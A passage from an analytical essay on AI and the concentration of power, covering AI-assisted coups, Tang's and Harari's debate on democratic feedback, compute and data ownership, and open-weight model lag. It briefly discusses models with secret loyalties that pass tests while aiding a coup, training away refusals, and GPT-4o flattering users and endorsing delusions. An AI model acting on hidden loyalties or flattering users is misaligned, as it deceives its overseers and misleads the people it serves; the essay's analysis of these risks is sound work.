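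Grid operators could cut off a data centre's electricity within hours, and it would stop working once its backup supply ran out. This protection may weaken as AI companies arrange their own electricity supplies. Amazon, for instance, paid $650 million for a data centre supplied by a nuclear plant.

Courts can declare an order unlawful on the day it is issued, but somebody has to enforce the ruling. At present a judge can count on police officers and officials, many of whom would obey the court over the president. If AI systems replaced most of them, the ruling would be enforced only if those systems obeyed it.

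Competition between AI companies may be the best protection in the near term. If several companies have models of similar quality, none has the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about, and the victims of a plot could use one company's AI against another's. Hadshar accepts that strong competition could spread power more evenly. In the Apex story, however, the government ends the competition by putting all American AI development under one council because it fears China.

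### Whether AI would refuse unlawful orders

Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and developers could train AI to do the same. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that AI agents, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, should serve their users only within the law and refuse orders that break core constitutional and criminal rules. Such a system might refuse illegal orders more dependably than a conscript, who may obey because he fears punishment.

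If one copy of a model refused an order, the others would probably refuse it too, so the uniformity that makes copies useful to plotters would also work against them. But a government that held the model's weights could try to train out its refusals, as Perplexity did with much of R1's censorship. This would take some chips and a few skilled people, far fewer than it takes to replace a mutinous army. A model with a secret loyalty could also obey the law in every test and still help whoever it was loyal to carry out a coup.

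To counter this threat, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers forbid their models to help with coups, audit them for hidden loyalties and protect the weights from tampering. In her interview, Hadshar also called for several branches of government to have the best AI, so that a court or legislature could check the information it gets from the executive's systems.

Someone also has to decide what the law is. During a disputed election, two people may both claim to be president, each with lawyers who support the claim. A soldier can wait for the Supreme Court to rule, and so could an AI system if its developer had trained it to do nothing until then. But a ruler who controlled the legislature could change the law first, and the system would then obey the new one. The system would also be no help against the oligarchs in Hadshar's example, because they can choose the candidates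 and shape the news without breaking any law.

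## The argument that open societies can find and fix problems quickly

A machine that obeys the law cannot protect people from a harm that is still legal. Tang wants the people who suffer such a harm to report it, propose a remedy and see the government adopt it within days. Tang made this argument to Harari on 30 June 2020, in a conversation moderated by Puja Ohlhaver, and returned to it in an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). Tang would put AI in the loop of humanity, using machines to help people listen to one another and act together, whereas many people want to keep humans "in the loop" of AI, usually by having them supervise the machines.

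### What elections cannot tell a government

Tang's case begins with a difference between laws and software. People can break a law and then argue in court that they were right to, as demonstrators did after they occupied Taiwan's parliament in 2014, but software doesn't give them that chance. Tang often ticks both "male" and "female" on paper forms, but as Harari pointed out, a computer form may not go to the next screen until the user picks one. A young programmer in California may have made that rule for people all over the world without much thought.

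Faults of this kind need to be corrected quickly, and elections are a poor way to do it. In Barmé's transcript, Tang likens voting to "three bits uploaded every four years". A bit is a choice between two options, so three bits are enough to pick one of eight candidates (2³ = 8), but the winner cannot learn from them which form or programme went wrong. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that written English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, a complaint of 200 letters contains about as much information as one voter's ballots over 67 elections, or about 267 years.

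Tang's alternative comes from programming. Programmers "fork" a program when they copy it and change the copy, and they "merge" the change when the original program adopts it. Tang wants citizens to do both with public services within 24 hours. Volunteers did something close to this in 2020 with maps of where to buy masks.

The fastest fix Tang described to Harari needed no programming. Taiwan was rationing masks, and nobody could choose the colour. One boy received only pink masks and was afraid his classmates would laugh at him. A friend rang the toll-free epidemic hotline, and the next day every medical officer at the daily press conference wore a pink mask.

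The officials already wanted boys to wear masks, and the remedy cost almost nothing, required no law and had no opponents. A company that profits from a fault would resist fixing it, and so might a police force that finds its new powers useful. The story shows how quickly a government can learn of a problem it is willing to fix, but it gives little evidence about governments that would rather not act.

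### Popper's case for small corrections

The philosopher Karl Popper made an older version of the argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "piecemeal" with "utopian" social engineering. A piecemeal reformer picks an urgent evil, changes one institution and checks whether things improve. A utopian reformer redesigns the whole society at once, so if the result is bad, nobody can tell which of the many changes caused it. The utopian also needs great power to carry out the plan, and is likely to use it against people who complain.

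In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper wrote that a planner can easily centralise power but cannot centralise all the knowledge scattered across individual minds. Harari suggested in his 2018 essay that AI may remove this obstacle. But even a ruler with perfect records would struggle to learn which changes had worked after making fifty at once.

Popper also thought that political theorists should ask how to keep bad rulers from doing too much damage, rather than who ought to rule. He valued democracy because voters can dismiss a government without bloodshed. A ballot can do this with only three bits of information. A hotline gathers far more information, but its callers cannot remove an official who ignores them.

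Some governments ignore public input. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examines how three governments, including those of Colombia and the United States, consulted citizens about AI, and concludes that none was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed and said that the public's comments had improved it, yet the plan kept the structure and content of the draft. Tang's faster channels therefore depend on elections, which are slower, because officials have more reason to respond to citizens if they could lose the next vote.

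### Data and oversight outside the centre

Tang wants citizens' groups to own the data they produce, so that neither a state nor a company has to hold it. The contact-tracing tool Logboard worked this way. Ohlhaver described the principle as separating control of data from its use. A cooperative could let an outside algorithm work on its members' records without handing them over, or it could refuse.

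Another of Tang's examples is a network for measuring air pollution. Volunteers put sensors costing less than $100 on school balconies and connect them to the mobile network for $16 a month. The readings go to a shared ledger, and Taiwan's national supercomputing centre keeps at least one copy. A school student with a better program for predicting pollution can run it on the centre's supercomputer without downloading any data. Citizens control the sensors but the state owns the supercomputer, so the example supports giving people the right to use a central computer more than it supports breaking it up.

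Tang told the AI Now Institute that oversight should also be spread out. Tang expects millions of AI agents across society, too many for any ministry to monitor. Even a totalitarian government that could watch them all would lack "defense in depth", meaning further layers of protection behind the first. Tang therefore wants the "plural sector" to examine AI systems and attack them to find their faults. This sector covers everything that is neither a government body nor run purely for profit, including cooperatives, campaign groups and some spiritual organisations.

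In undated remarks on archive.tw, Tang conceded that most decisions made this way are imperfect, but thought them unlikely to do terrible harm to a whole society. That is plausible where each group decides about its own affairs, but less so for a model that millions of people use, because a single fault reaches all of them. Outside auditors might find such a fault, but they can examine a closed model properly only if the company gives them access.

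### Plurality

Tang developed these ideas into a political programme called Plurality with the economist E. Glen Weyl. The name comes from Tang's job title as digital minister, since the Mandarin word *shuwei* means both "digital" and "plural". Their book *Plurality* argues that technology and democracy are in conflict because of what governments and investors chose to fund, and that they could choose differently.

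*A Widening Gulf*, a chapter of Plurality, describes two opposite threats. "Anti-social" technologies, such as social media and some cryptocurrencies, loosen the ties between people and weaken law enforcement. "Centralizing" ones, including AI, help governments and small groups of engineers control everybody else. Acemoglu and Robinson, whose theory of democracy Garfinkel used, have described freedom as a narrow corridor between social collapse and authoritarian rule. Weyl and Tang think technology is narrowing the corridor from both sides. They would not consider it enough to break up central power if people then became less able to act together.

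The chapter concedes to Harari that models improve greatly with more data and capital, and that societies which pool both have tended to pull ahead in the perceived AI race. It also admits that democracies have been slow to adopt technology. Voting rules have barely changed in a century. In the United Nations' 2022 index of digital government, the United Arab Emirates came 13th, Kazakhstan 28th and Saudi Arabia 31st, all ahead of Canada, Italy, Brazil and Mexico. But the index measures online services, connections and skills, so a government can score well without allowing criticism.

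Polis, an open-source program for consulting large groups, is an example of what Weyl and Tang would build instead. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's but cannot reply, which Tang says leaves "no room for trolls to grow". The software groups people who vote alike and promotes statements that several groups support.

Suppose it scores each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, roughly as Polis does. With a majority group of 800 people and a minority group of 200, two statements might fare as follows.

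| Statement | Agreement in majority | Agreement in minority | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.095 |
| B | 75% | 70% | 74% | 0.525 |

A simple vote would put A first, but the score strongly favours B. People who want attention for their ideas therefore have a reason to write something their opponents can accept. In the University of Oxford's podcast *AI and Democracy* (2025), Tang recalled that when Taiwan used Polis in 2015 to discuss the taxi company Uber, participants on all sides agreed that insurance mattered.

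The scoring has a drawback when the problem is concentrated power. If the minority in the table were people who profited from a fault, their opposition would defeat the proposal to fix it. A method for finding common ground works best on disputes where both sides can gain, but some limits on power will leave powerful companies or officials worse off.

### If people's wishes can be manipulated

Harari agreed with Tang that hearing from voters once in four years is not enough. He also thought that people can correct a biased program more easily than a biased person, whose prejudice may persist however often it is explained to them. But he doubted that faster feedback would save democracy, because a democracy treats people's desires and feelings as the final authority. If somebody can change what people want, faster feedback only reports the altered wishes sooner.

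Harari's example was the attention business. Companies told clever engineers to raise the time people spent on an app from 30 minutes a day to an hour, and the engineers found that fear, hatred and greed worked best. He said in 2020 that the full ability to "hack" human beings was still in the future.

Some later experiments support him. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, cites a study of 900 people in which GPT-4 debated public questions with participants. When it had their personal details, the odds that they agreed with it were over 80% higher than in a comparison without personalised arguments. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of agreeing, that raises the chance to about 64%. The effect is large, but changing someone's opinion in one debate is far short of controlling what they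 want. The draft also describes fears about online "filter bubbles" as overstated, because recommendation algorithms have had little effect compared with other influences.

An episode at OpenAI in 2025 supports both sides. The company released a version of its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their delusions. According to Tang on the Oxford podcast, OpenAI relied on tests of which answers users preferred and overlooked warnings from people who had examined the model's behaviour more closely. Rapid feedback from users had produced the fault, as Harari might have predicted. Public complaints then led OpenAI to withdraw the version within days, as Tang would expect, but this flattery was crude enough for users to notice.

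### Several assistants and a public record of harms

Tang divided Harari's objection in two. Advertisers who manipulate voters in secret are a problem of accountability, which Taiwan had tackled by pressing platforms to disclose political advertisements. The harder problem is a benign adviser that knows its user well but gradually narrows what the user can imagine, as parents also do. Tang proposed using several AI assistants that compare their advice, so that if one kept advising the user badly, the others could warn them.

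Tang also takes personal precautions, such as using a phone without a touchscreen, which collects too little data to support good guesses about its owner, and a browser add-on that removes the Facebook feed but leaves the search function. Tang compared these measures to the early defences against junk email, which individuals installed before society agreed on how to treat it. However, slightly slanted advice may be harder to recognise than junk email.

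Harari accepted that having many advisers helps, but he said that algorithms would still shape people's values as people relied on them for more decisions. At 44, he thought a machine could not easily change his core values, but a child raised with an AI mentor would have no earlier values against which to judge its advice. He added that a mentor might instead broaden a child's tastes, for example by working out the best moment to introduce unfamiliar music.

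Having several assistants gives less protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three assistants has a 10% chance of misleading its user on some question. If their errors are independent, all three mislead their users only 0.1% of the time. But if about half of each assistant's errors come from a flaw all three share, that rises to about 5%.

Shared flaws are likely when a few companies train similar models on similar data. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, including Tang, warn that similarly tuned models may narrow the range of arguments people encounter. They recommend that public bodies run several models side by side and look for disagreements, though their draft notes that they do not all endorse every claim. Comparing models to counter manipulation therefore requires some competition between AI developers, and becomes less effective as computing power concentrates.

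Tang also wants to measure harms in public. In talks on archive.tw and in the AI Now interview, Tang proposed tracking "polarization per minute" on social media, abbreviated to PPM like parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. A country could then refuse a foreign model until the harm stopped. In the conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published, Tang told Harris that the aim was to gather reports from many people continuously, as the epidemic hotline did, and to respond to them at a daily briefing.

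Tang offered no formula for measuring polarisation, whereas carbon dioxide has an agreed unit. A platform could lower its polarisation score by hiding political arguments, and a frightened population might score very low. Tang partly addressed this in a 2025 interview on archive.tw, recommending measuring whether common ground widens as well as whether harm falls. That would not settle Harari's point, since people may agree only because the same model persuaded them all.

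### Flooded channels

A government that invites everyone to report problems also has to read the reports. The effort of writing to an official used to limit the number of reports, but AI has removed most of that effort.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outsiders linked a surge of requests to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. In most of the 84 cases, people acting in good faith used AI to write the text and did the rest by hand.

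The collection cannot show how much of the rise AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT appeared. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far and expect governments to be able to stop most floods. The fastest remedies are a problem for Tang's argument because they make it harder for citizens to be heard. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a consultation on energy. Fees and compulsory appointments deter poor people most. Redesigning a service avoids this, but it can take years.

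Governments can also use AI to read AI-written text. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes software that groups public comments by the issues they raise and flags near-copies. Officials could then count form letters as a sign of how many people care, without treating each one as separate technical evidence. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a biased sorting program would determine whose views reach officials.

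They see more promise in Polis and in panels of citizens chosen by lot. Polis has people vote on short statements, which makes it harder to flood with text, and nobody can join a panel by sending more messages. Both methods still need a way to check that each participant is a real and separate person. A panel can judge a problem that its organisers have already noticed, but it would not have uncovered the problem with pink masks, as the hotline did.

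### Whether repairs can keep pace

A small model helps to test Tang's claim that fixes can keep up with threats. Suppose that *a* new threats appear in an average month and that institutions can resolve *r*. The backlog grows without limit if *a* is larger than *r*, but if *r* is larger, it rises after a bad month and then falls again. In the simplest version with random arrivals and repair times, the average number of unresolved threats is a/(r − a), and each takes an average of 1/(r − a) months to resolve. The table assumes that institutions can resolve ten threats a month.

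| New threats per month | Average number unresolved | Average time to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 6 days |
| 8 | 4 | 15 days |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 months |
| 11 | Grows by about 1 a month | Keeps growing |

Delays get much worse as institutions approach the limit of what they can handle, so a country needs spare capacity to respond quickly. False reports use up that capacity too. Three invented threats a month on top of eight real ones would put the country in the last row of the table.

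The model so far assumes that every threat can wait its turn. Now suppose that each has a small chance *p* of disabling the repair mechanism itself, for instance by letting a ruler take over the courts and the press. As with the recruits to a plot, the chances multiply, so the probability that the mechanism survives *n* threats is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each threat has a 1% chance of being fatal, the chance of surviving 50 threats is about 60%, and the chance of surviving 200 is 13%. If the damage happens at once, the speed of repair doesn't affect these odds, so a government that fixes ordinary problems in an hour is no safer than one that takes a month. Stronger restraints that cut the risk from each threat to 0.1% would raise the chance of surviving 50 threats to 95%.

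Speed does help against slower takeovers. If a ruler replaces judges one at a time instead of arresting them all overnight, opponents have a chance to react. Suppose an unresolved threat has a 2% chance per month of disabling the mechanism. If repairs take half a month, *p* is about 1%, as before. Halving the repair time halves *p* and raises the chance of surviving 50 threats from about 60% to 78%.

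The chance that a society loses its ability to find and fix problems may also change over time. A country that survives one attempt to remove that ability might strengthen its courts, which would lower the chance. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that the chance could rise instead. They cite Acemoglu's argument that AI can concentrate wealth in ways that weaken the political organisations a society needs to correct itself. Each unrepaired harm would then make the next one harder to repair.

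Tang's layers of protection do better in this model than speed alone. Suppose a country has two repair mechanisms, such as independent courts and a free press, and each threat has a separate 1% chance of disabling each one. If the one still working can always restore the other before the next threat arrives, each threat has only a 0.01% chance of leaving the country with neither. Its chance of surviving 50 threats is then 99.5%. But if the same government appoints the judges and owns the broadcasters, it can disable both mechanisms at once, and the second adds almost no protection.

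## How concentrated computing power and data are

Competition between AI developers protects people from slanted advice and people plotting to seize power. How much competition is possible depends on who holds computing power and data today and whether the leaders can stay ahead.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five American hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of these come from chips it designed itself.

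Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold by dividing the revenue of Nvidia and other sellers by average prices. Nvidia tells investors that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and financial analysts estimate how much each of them buys. Epoch compares those estimates with the companies' reported spending and adjusts them. It also accounts for the discounts that large buyers receive. If large buyers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the average customer. For example, if they make up half the market and receive a 10% discount, they get about 6% more chips per dollar.

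The estimate has gaps. Nobody has a full breakdown of the smaller owners, who hold roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia chips. Sellers book revenue weeks or months before the chips are in use. The count also omits Meta's and Microsoft's own chips. An earlier version from Epoch AI put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, so a difference of a few points means little. Both versions showed the share rising.

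By the end of November 2026, Epoch AI had not published ownership shares for later quarters, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Nvidia reported that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, which would lower the hyperscalers' share. But Epoch estimates that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

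Some of those chips are for Anthropic, which has ordered $21 billion worth. Broadcom planned to supply one gigawatt in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would provide as much computing power as about 1.4 million H100s, more than Oracle owned at the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' share of compute could therefore fall without any compute reaching a new user, because Anthropic would own some of what it now rents.

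### Who uses them

Companies that own AI chips often rent them out or use them for something other than frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
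| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running at the time if chips take three months to install, so the five developers used about 38% of the total. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running and the share is about half.

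Much of the rest is used for more routine work. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. At Meta, the systems that choose posts and advertisements used roughly half in mid-2025, according to outside estimates. Those systems are Tang's main example of AI that decides for people, so a count of frontier developers' chips leaves out some of the compute that worries Tang most.

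OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, faster than the world's. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of world compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. Their share after t years is then

20% × (4/3)ᵗ

which gives 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth can last. Once the two companies used most of the world's chips, they could keep quadrupling only if total spending on AI infrastructure, already near $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

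Renting also makes some developers dependent on their competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by xAI, and part of that data centre's successor. A developer in that position decides what its models do, but the data centre's owner could slow or stop them.

### The split between countries

China's share of just over 5% is smaller than that of any of the four largest American hyperscalers, but it leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise the share to between 7% and 13%.

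The difference also shows between individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly as many as the world's largest site had in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's records. By November 2026, Horinger had 7% of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

US export controls keep the best chips from China, and Huawei is short of the fast memory it needs to make its own AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China supplied in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

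Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. National governments usually promote these projects, but companies own them. The ownership figures classify chips by their owner's nationality, not their location. An American company's data centre in Europe therefore counts as American, though the host government could send inspectors or cut off its electricity.

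### What a competition authority would make of it

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives totals for the five hyperscalers from Epoch's data, and Epoch's documentation covers CoreWeave and xAI. The shares below assume a world total of 20 million.

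| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25.0% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5.0% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 2.8% | 8 |
| Total | 15.65 million | 78.3% | 1,265 |

CoreWeave is probably the sixth-largest owner, so none of the remaining owners should hold more than 4.3%, and together they can add at most about 90 points to the index. The index is therefore between 1,265 and about 1,360, which is about what it would be if seven or eight companies of equal size owned everything.

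Under the merger guidelines that US authorities issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The index for AI compute is below that. Officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. When companies with percentage shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab. A merger between Microsoft and Oracle would add 175 points but leave the index below 1,800. A merger between Google and Microsoft would add 875 points and bring it well above 1,800.

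A competition authority would first have to define the market, though. Meta doesn't rent out compute, so a developer looking for a supplier has fewer choices than the table suggests. A developer whose software runs on Nvidia chips may also find it costly to switch to Google's. Supply was so tight in early 2026 that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. Nvidia, however, invests in smaller cloud companies to stop a few large ones from dominating its sales.

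Concentration is much greater further up the supply chain. Carvalho reports that TSMC makes 92% of the most advanced processors and Samsung makes the rest, which gives an index of about 8,500. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print these processors, so the index for that market is 10,000, the maximum.

The index also treats each owner as independent. That is reasonable if the worry is a takeover by one company, since Microsoft and Amazon would both have reason to resist Google, but not if a government can give orders to all of them at once. All seven owners in the table are American, and counting them as one gives an index above 6,000. Renting compute from several American companies does little to protect a country if the US government orders them all to cut it off.

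### Which data is scarce

Nobody has worked out comparable ownership shares for data, because it has no common unit like the H100-equivalent and can be copied without removing the original. Public text, platforms' records of their users, state records and synthetic data differ in how easily a rival can get them.

Public web text is running short, but no one company holds it. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the training data used per active weight in open-weight language models grew 3.1-fold a year between 2022 and mid-2025. That is nearly tenfold in two years, faster than people produce new text. All developers face this shortage, so it gives none of them a lead by itself, but it does make private text more valuable.

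Platforms hold a lot of private text. OpenAI has around a billion users. If each typed 100 words a day, or about 133 tokens, they would produce 49 trillion tokens a year, about three times the roughly 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 in 2024. Much of this text would be repetitive, and contracts and privacy law prevent OpenAI from training on some of it.

Companies that hold such data have not necessarily built the best general models. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the leading public model in early December 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has neither a search engine nor a social network. Meta has the posts of billions of people, yet the Muse Spark model it released in April scored slightly below OpenAI's best model in Epoch AI's capabilities index.

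User data matters more for the products that generate it. A search engine learns from which results people click, so the one with the most users can improve fastest. Feeds and advertising work in a similar way. In 2025, a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

State records are the scarcest kind of data, because often only one body has them, but developers of general models don't need them. Harari's database of a billion people would be more useful for monitoring those people, or perhaps for medical research, than for building a better chatbot.

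Synthetic data is training data that models generate. A developer can have a model attempt many mathematical problems or programs, keep the answers that a checker confirms, and train the next model on them. At $1 per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $1 million, or $50 million if the developer keeps only one in every 50. That is 0.1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. In subjects where a machine can check the answers, developers with enough chips can therefore make up for a shortage of data. Synthetic data cannot supply new facts about particular people, and it spreads easily because competitors can also collect a model's answers.

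Some valuable data belongs to small groups. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that made them. Large companies had little commercial reason to collect these recordings. Outsiders can learn little about the data behind most published models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further, releasing its data and training code along with the weights.

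### How far behind open-weight models are

Models that anyone can download are not clearly falling further behind closed ones, as they should be if compute gave its owners a lasting lead. Raschka measured how far behind each open-weight model was by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which used a different index, gave an average lag of four months since January, up slightly from about three in October 2025.

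The gap between open and closed models widens and narrows as new models appear. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes how Mixtral, a French open model, seemed to be approaching GPT-4 in late 2023 before OpenAI pulled ahead again with two new versions.

The true lag could be longer for several reasons. Developers may tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The lag also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a longer lag for finding and exploiting software flaws. All these comparisons use released models, and the companies may have better unreleased ones.

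Open-weight developers have come this close with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models in Barry's comparison. This may be partly because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and from their models' answers, which would keep the gap short without closing it. Open-weight models also depend on developers choosing to publish the weights, and Amazon, which made Ergo, is the third-largest owner of compute.

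Falling costs also help developers that trail the leaders. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. In 2025 the best models that could run on a home computer's graphics card matched the performance that frontier models had reached a year or less before. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company would struggle to keep an advantage if it stopped advancing.

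### Training on scattered machines

Several small owners might also pool their chips over long distances, but this is difficult because the chips normally have to combine their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, every exchange would move 200 gigabytes, which would take about 27 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. If each step took ten seconds to compute, the chips would spend over 99% of their time waiting.

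The sites can instead train separately for, say, 500 steps and then average their results. The chips would then work about 76% of the time, even over the same slow connection. But the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so each step may improve the model less.

Faster connections also reduce the waiting. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by a data centre contractor, describes a Chinese network that links computing sites in 40 cities and reportedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure comes from the project's promoters. The network is also not an example of small owners pooling their machines. A state or a hyperscaler can use the same techniques to combine its own sites, so machines spread across many places may still be under one organisation's control.

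Well-funded developers are still putting more chips in one place. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the distance between chips no longer mattered, developers would have less reason to build such sites and could put chips wherever electricity was cheapest.

### When a lead of a few months matters

A model three months behind the most advanced ones is good enough for many of the protections discussed so far. A court could use it to check a ministry's reasoning, or a voter to get a second opinion on a merger.

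A short lead matters more when whoever holds it can do lasting damage before others catch up. A coup, for example, can be over in days. In computer security, the side with the better model may find a flaw months before the other side can. That helps democracies if the model's developer warns the software's makers. Defenders then need to install the repair before an open-weight model catches up, and they may have little time. Epoch researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack.

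How much a lag matters also depends on how fast models improve. A common measure of progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. If that length doubles every T months, a leader who is L months ahead can handle tasks 2^(L/T) times as long. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which makes the leader's tasks 1.74 times as long. If AI research by AI cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would make them 21 times as long. Hadshar fears that a small lead could grow quickly in this way, and past lags cannot rule that out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that lag is usually measured as the time since the leaders were where the followers are now, and the followers may need longer than that to reach the leaders' present position.

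Organisations with the same model can still differ in power, because the one with more chips can run more copies. If OpenAI and the Horinger data centre ran the same model on all their chips, OpenAI could run about 21 times as many copies. The extra copies would be an advantage in research, hacking or any other work that improves with more attempts.

Surveillance hardly depends on having the newest AI models, because a police force can read messages with last year's. Control over personal records may therefore restrain surveillance more than control over the newest chips.

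## Whether pooling information in one place leads to better decisions

Harari expects that a government that pools personal records could make better decisions in general, about harvests and hospitals as well as policing dissidents. For that to happen, useful knowledge has to reach the centre and still be accurate when it arrives.

### Hayek's objection to central planning

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered economists who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he thought many economic decisions depend on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". For example, a shipper makes a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or spare stock that could cover a gap in supplies.

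Planners would struggle to use such knowledge because some of it is out of date within days and it would reach them as statistics. Officials produce statistics by grouping together goods that differ in location and quality, and those differences may determine whether a particular shipment is worth making. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

That person still needs to know something about the wider economy, and can learn it from prices. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive. Manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin, and some switch to substitutes, without anyone having to gather all the facts in one place.

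Computers have weakened Hayek's point about statistics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) describe in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* how the retailer Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Managers at headquarters could then see how each product was selling in each shop instead of working from totals. Other local knowledge, such as a foreman's sense of which worker is about to quit, is harder to record.

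### How AI could move decisions to headquarters

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider what would happen if AI could do all human mental work. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. Each of the three can make an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Later they bargain over the profit. A manager who could leave and still earn something can demand a larger share, so ownership of the cafés affects how much effort each of them makes.

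The result depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is the factor by which running the cafés together multiplies the return on effort, and it is at least 1. The other, α, is the share of a manager's ordinary return that the manager could earn without headquarters, from 0 to 1. The model divides the profit by the Shapley value, which pays people the average of what they add over every order in which the three could join the business. Leaving out a term that is the same under both arrangements, a manager's incentive to make an effort is proportional to

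λ/6 if headquarters owns the cafés, and

1/6 + α/2 if the managers own them.

The weights come from counting. Three people can join in six orders. A given manager joins immediately after headquarters, with the other manager still absent, in one of them, and joins before headquarters in three. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

λ > 1 + 3α

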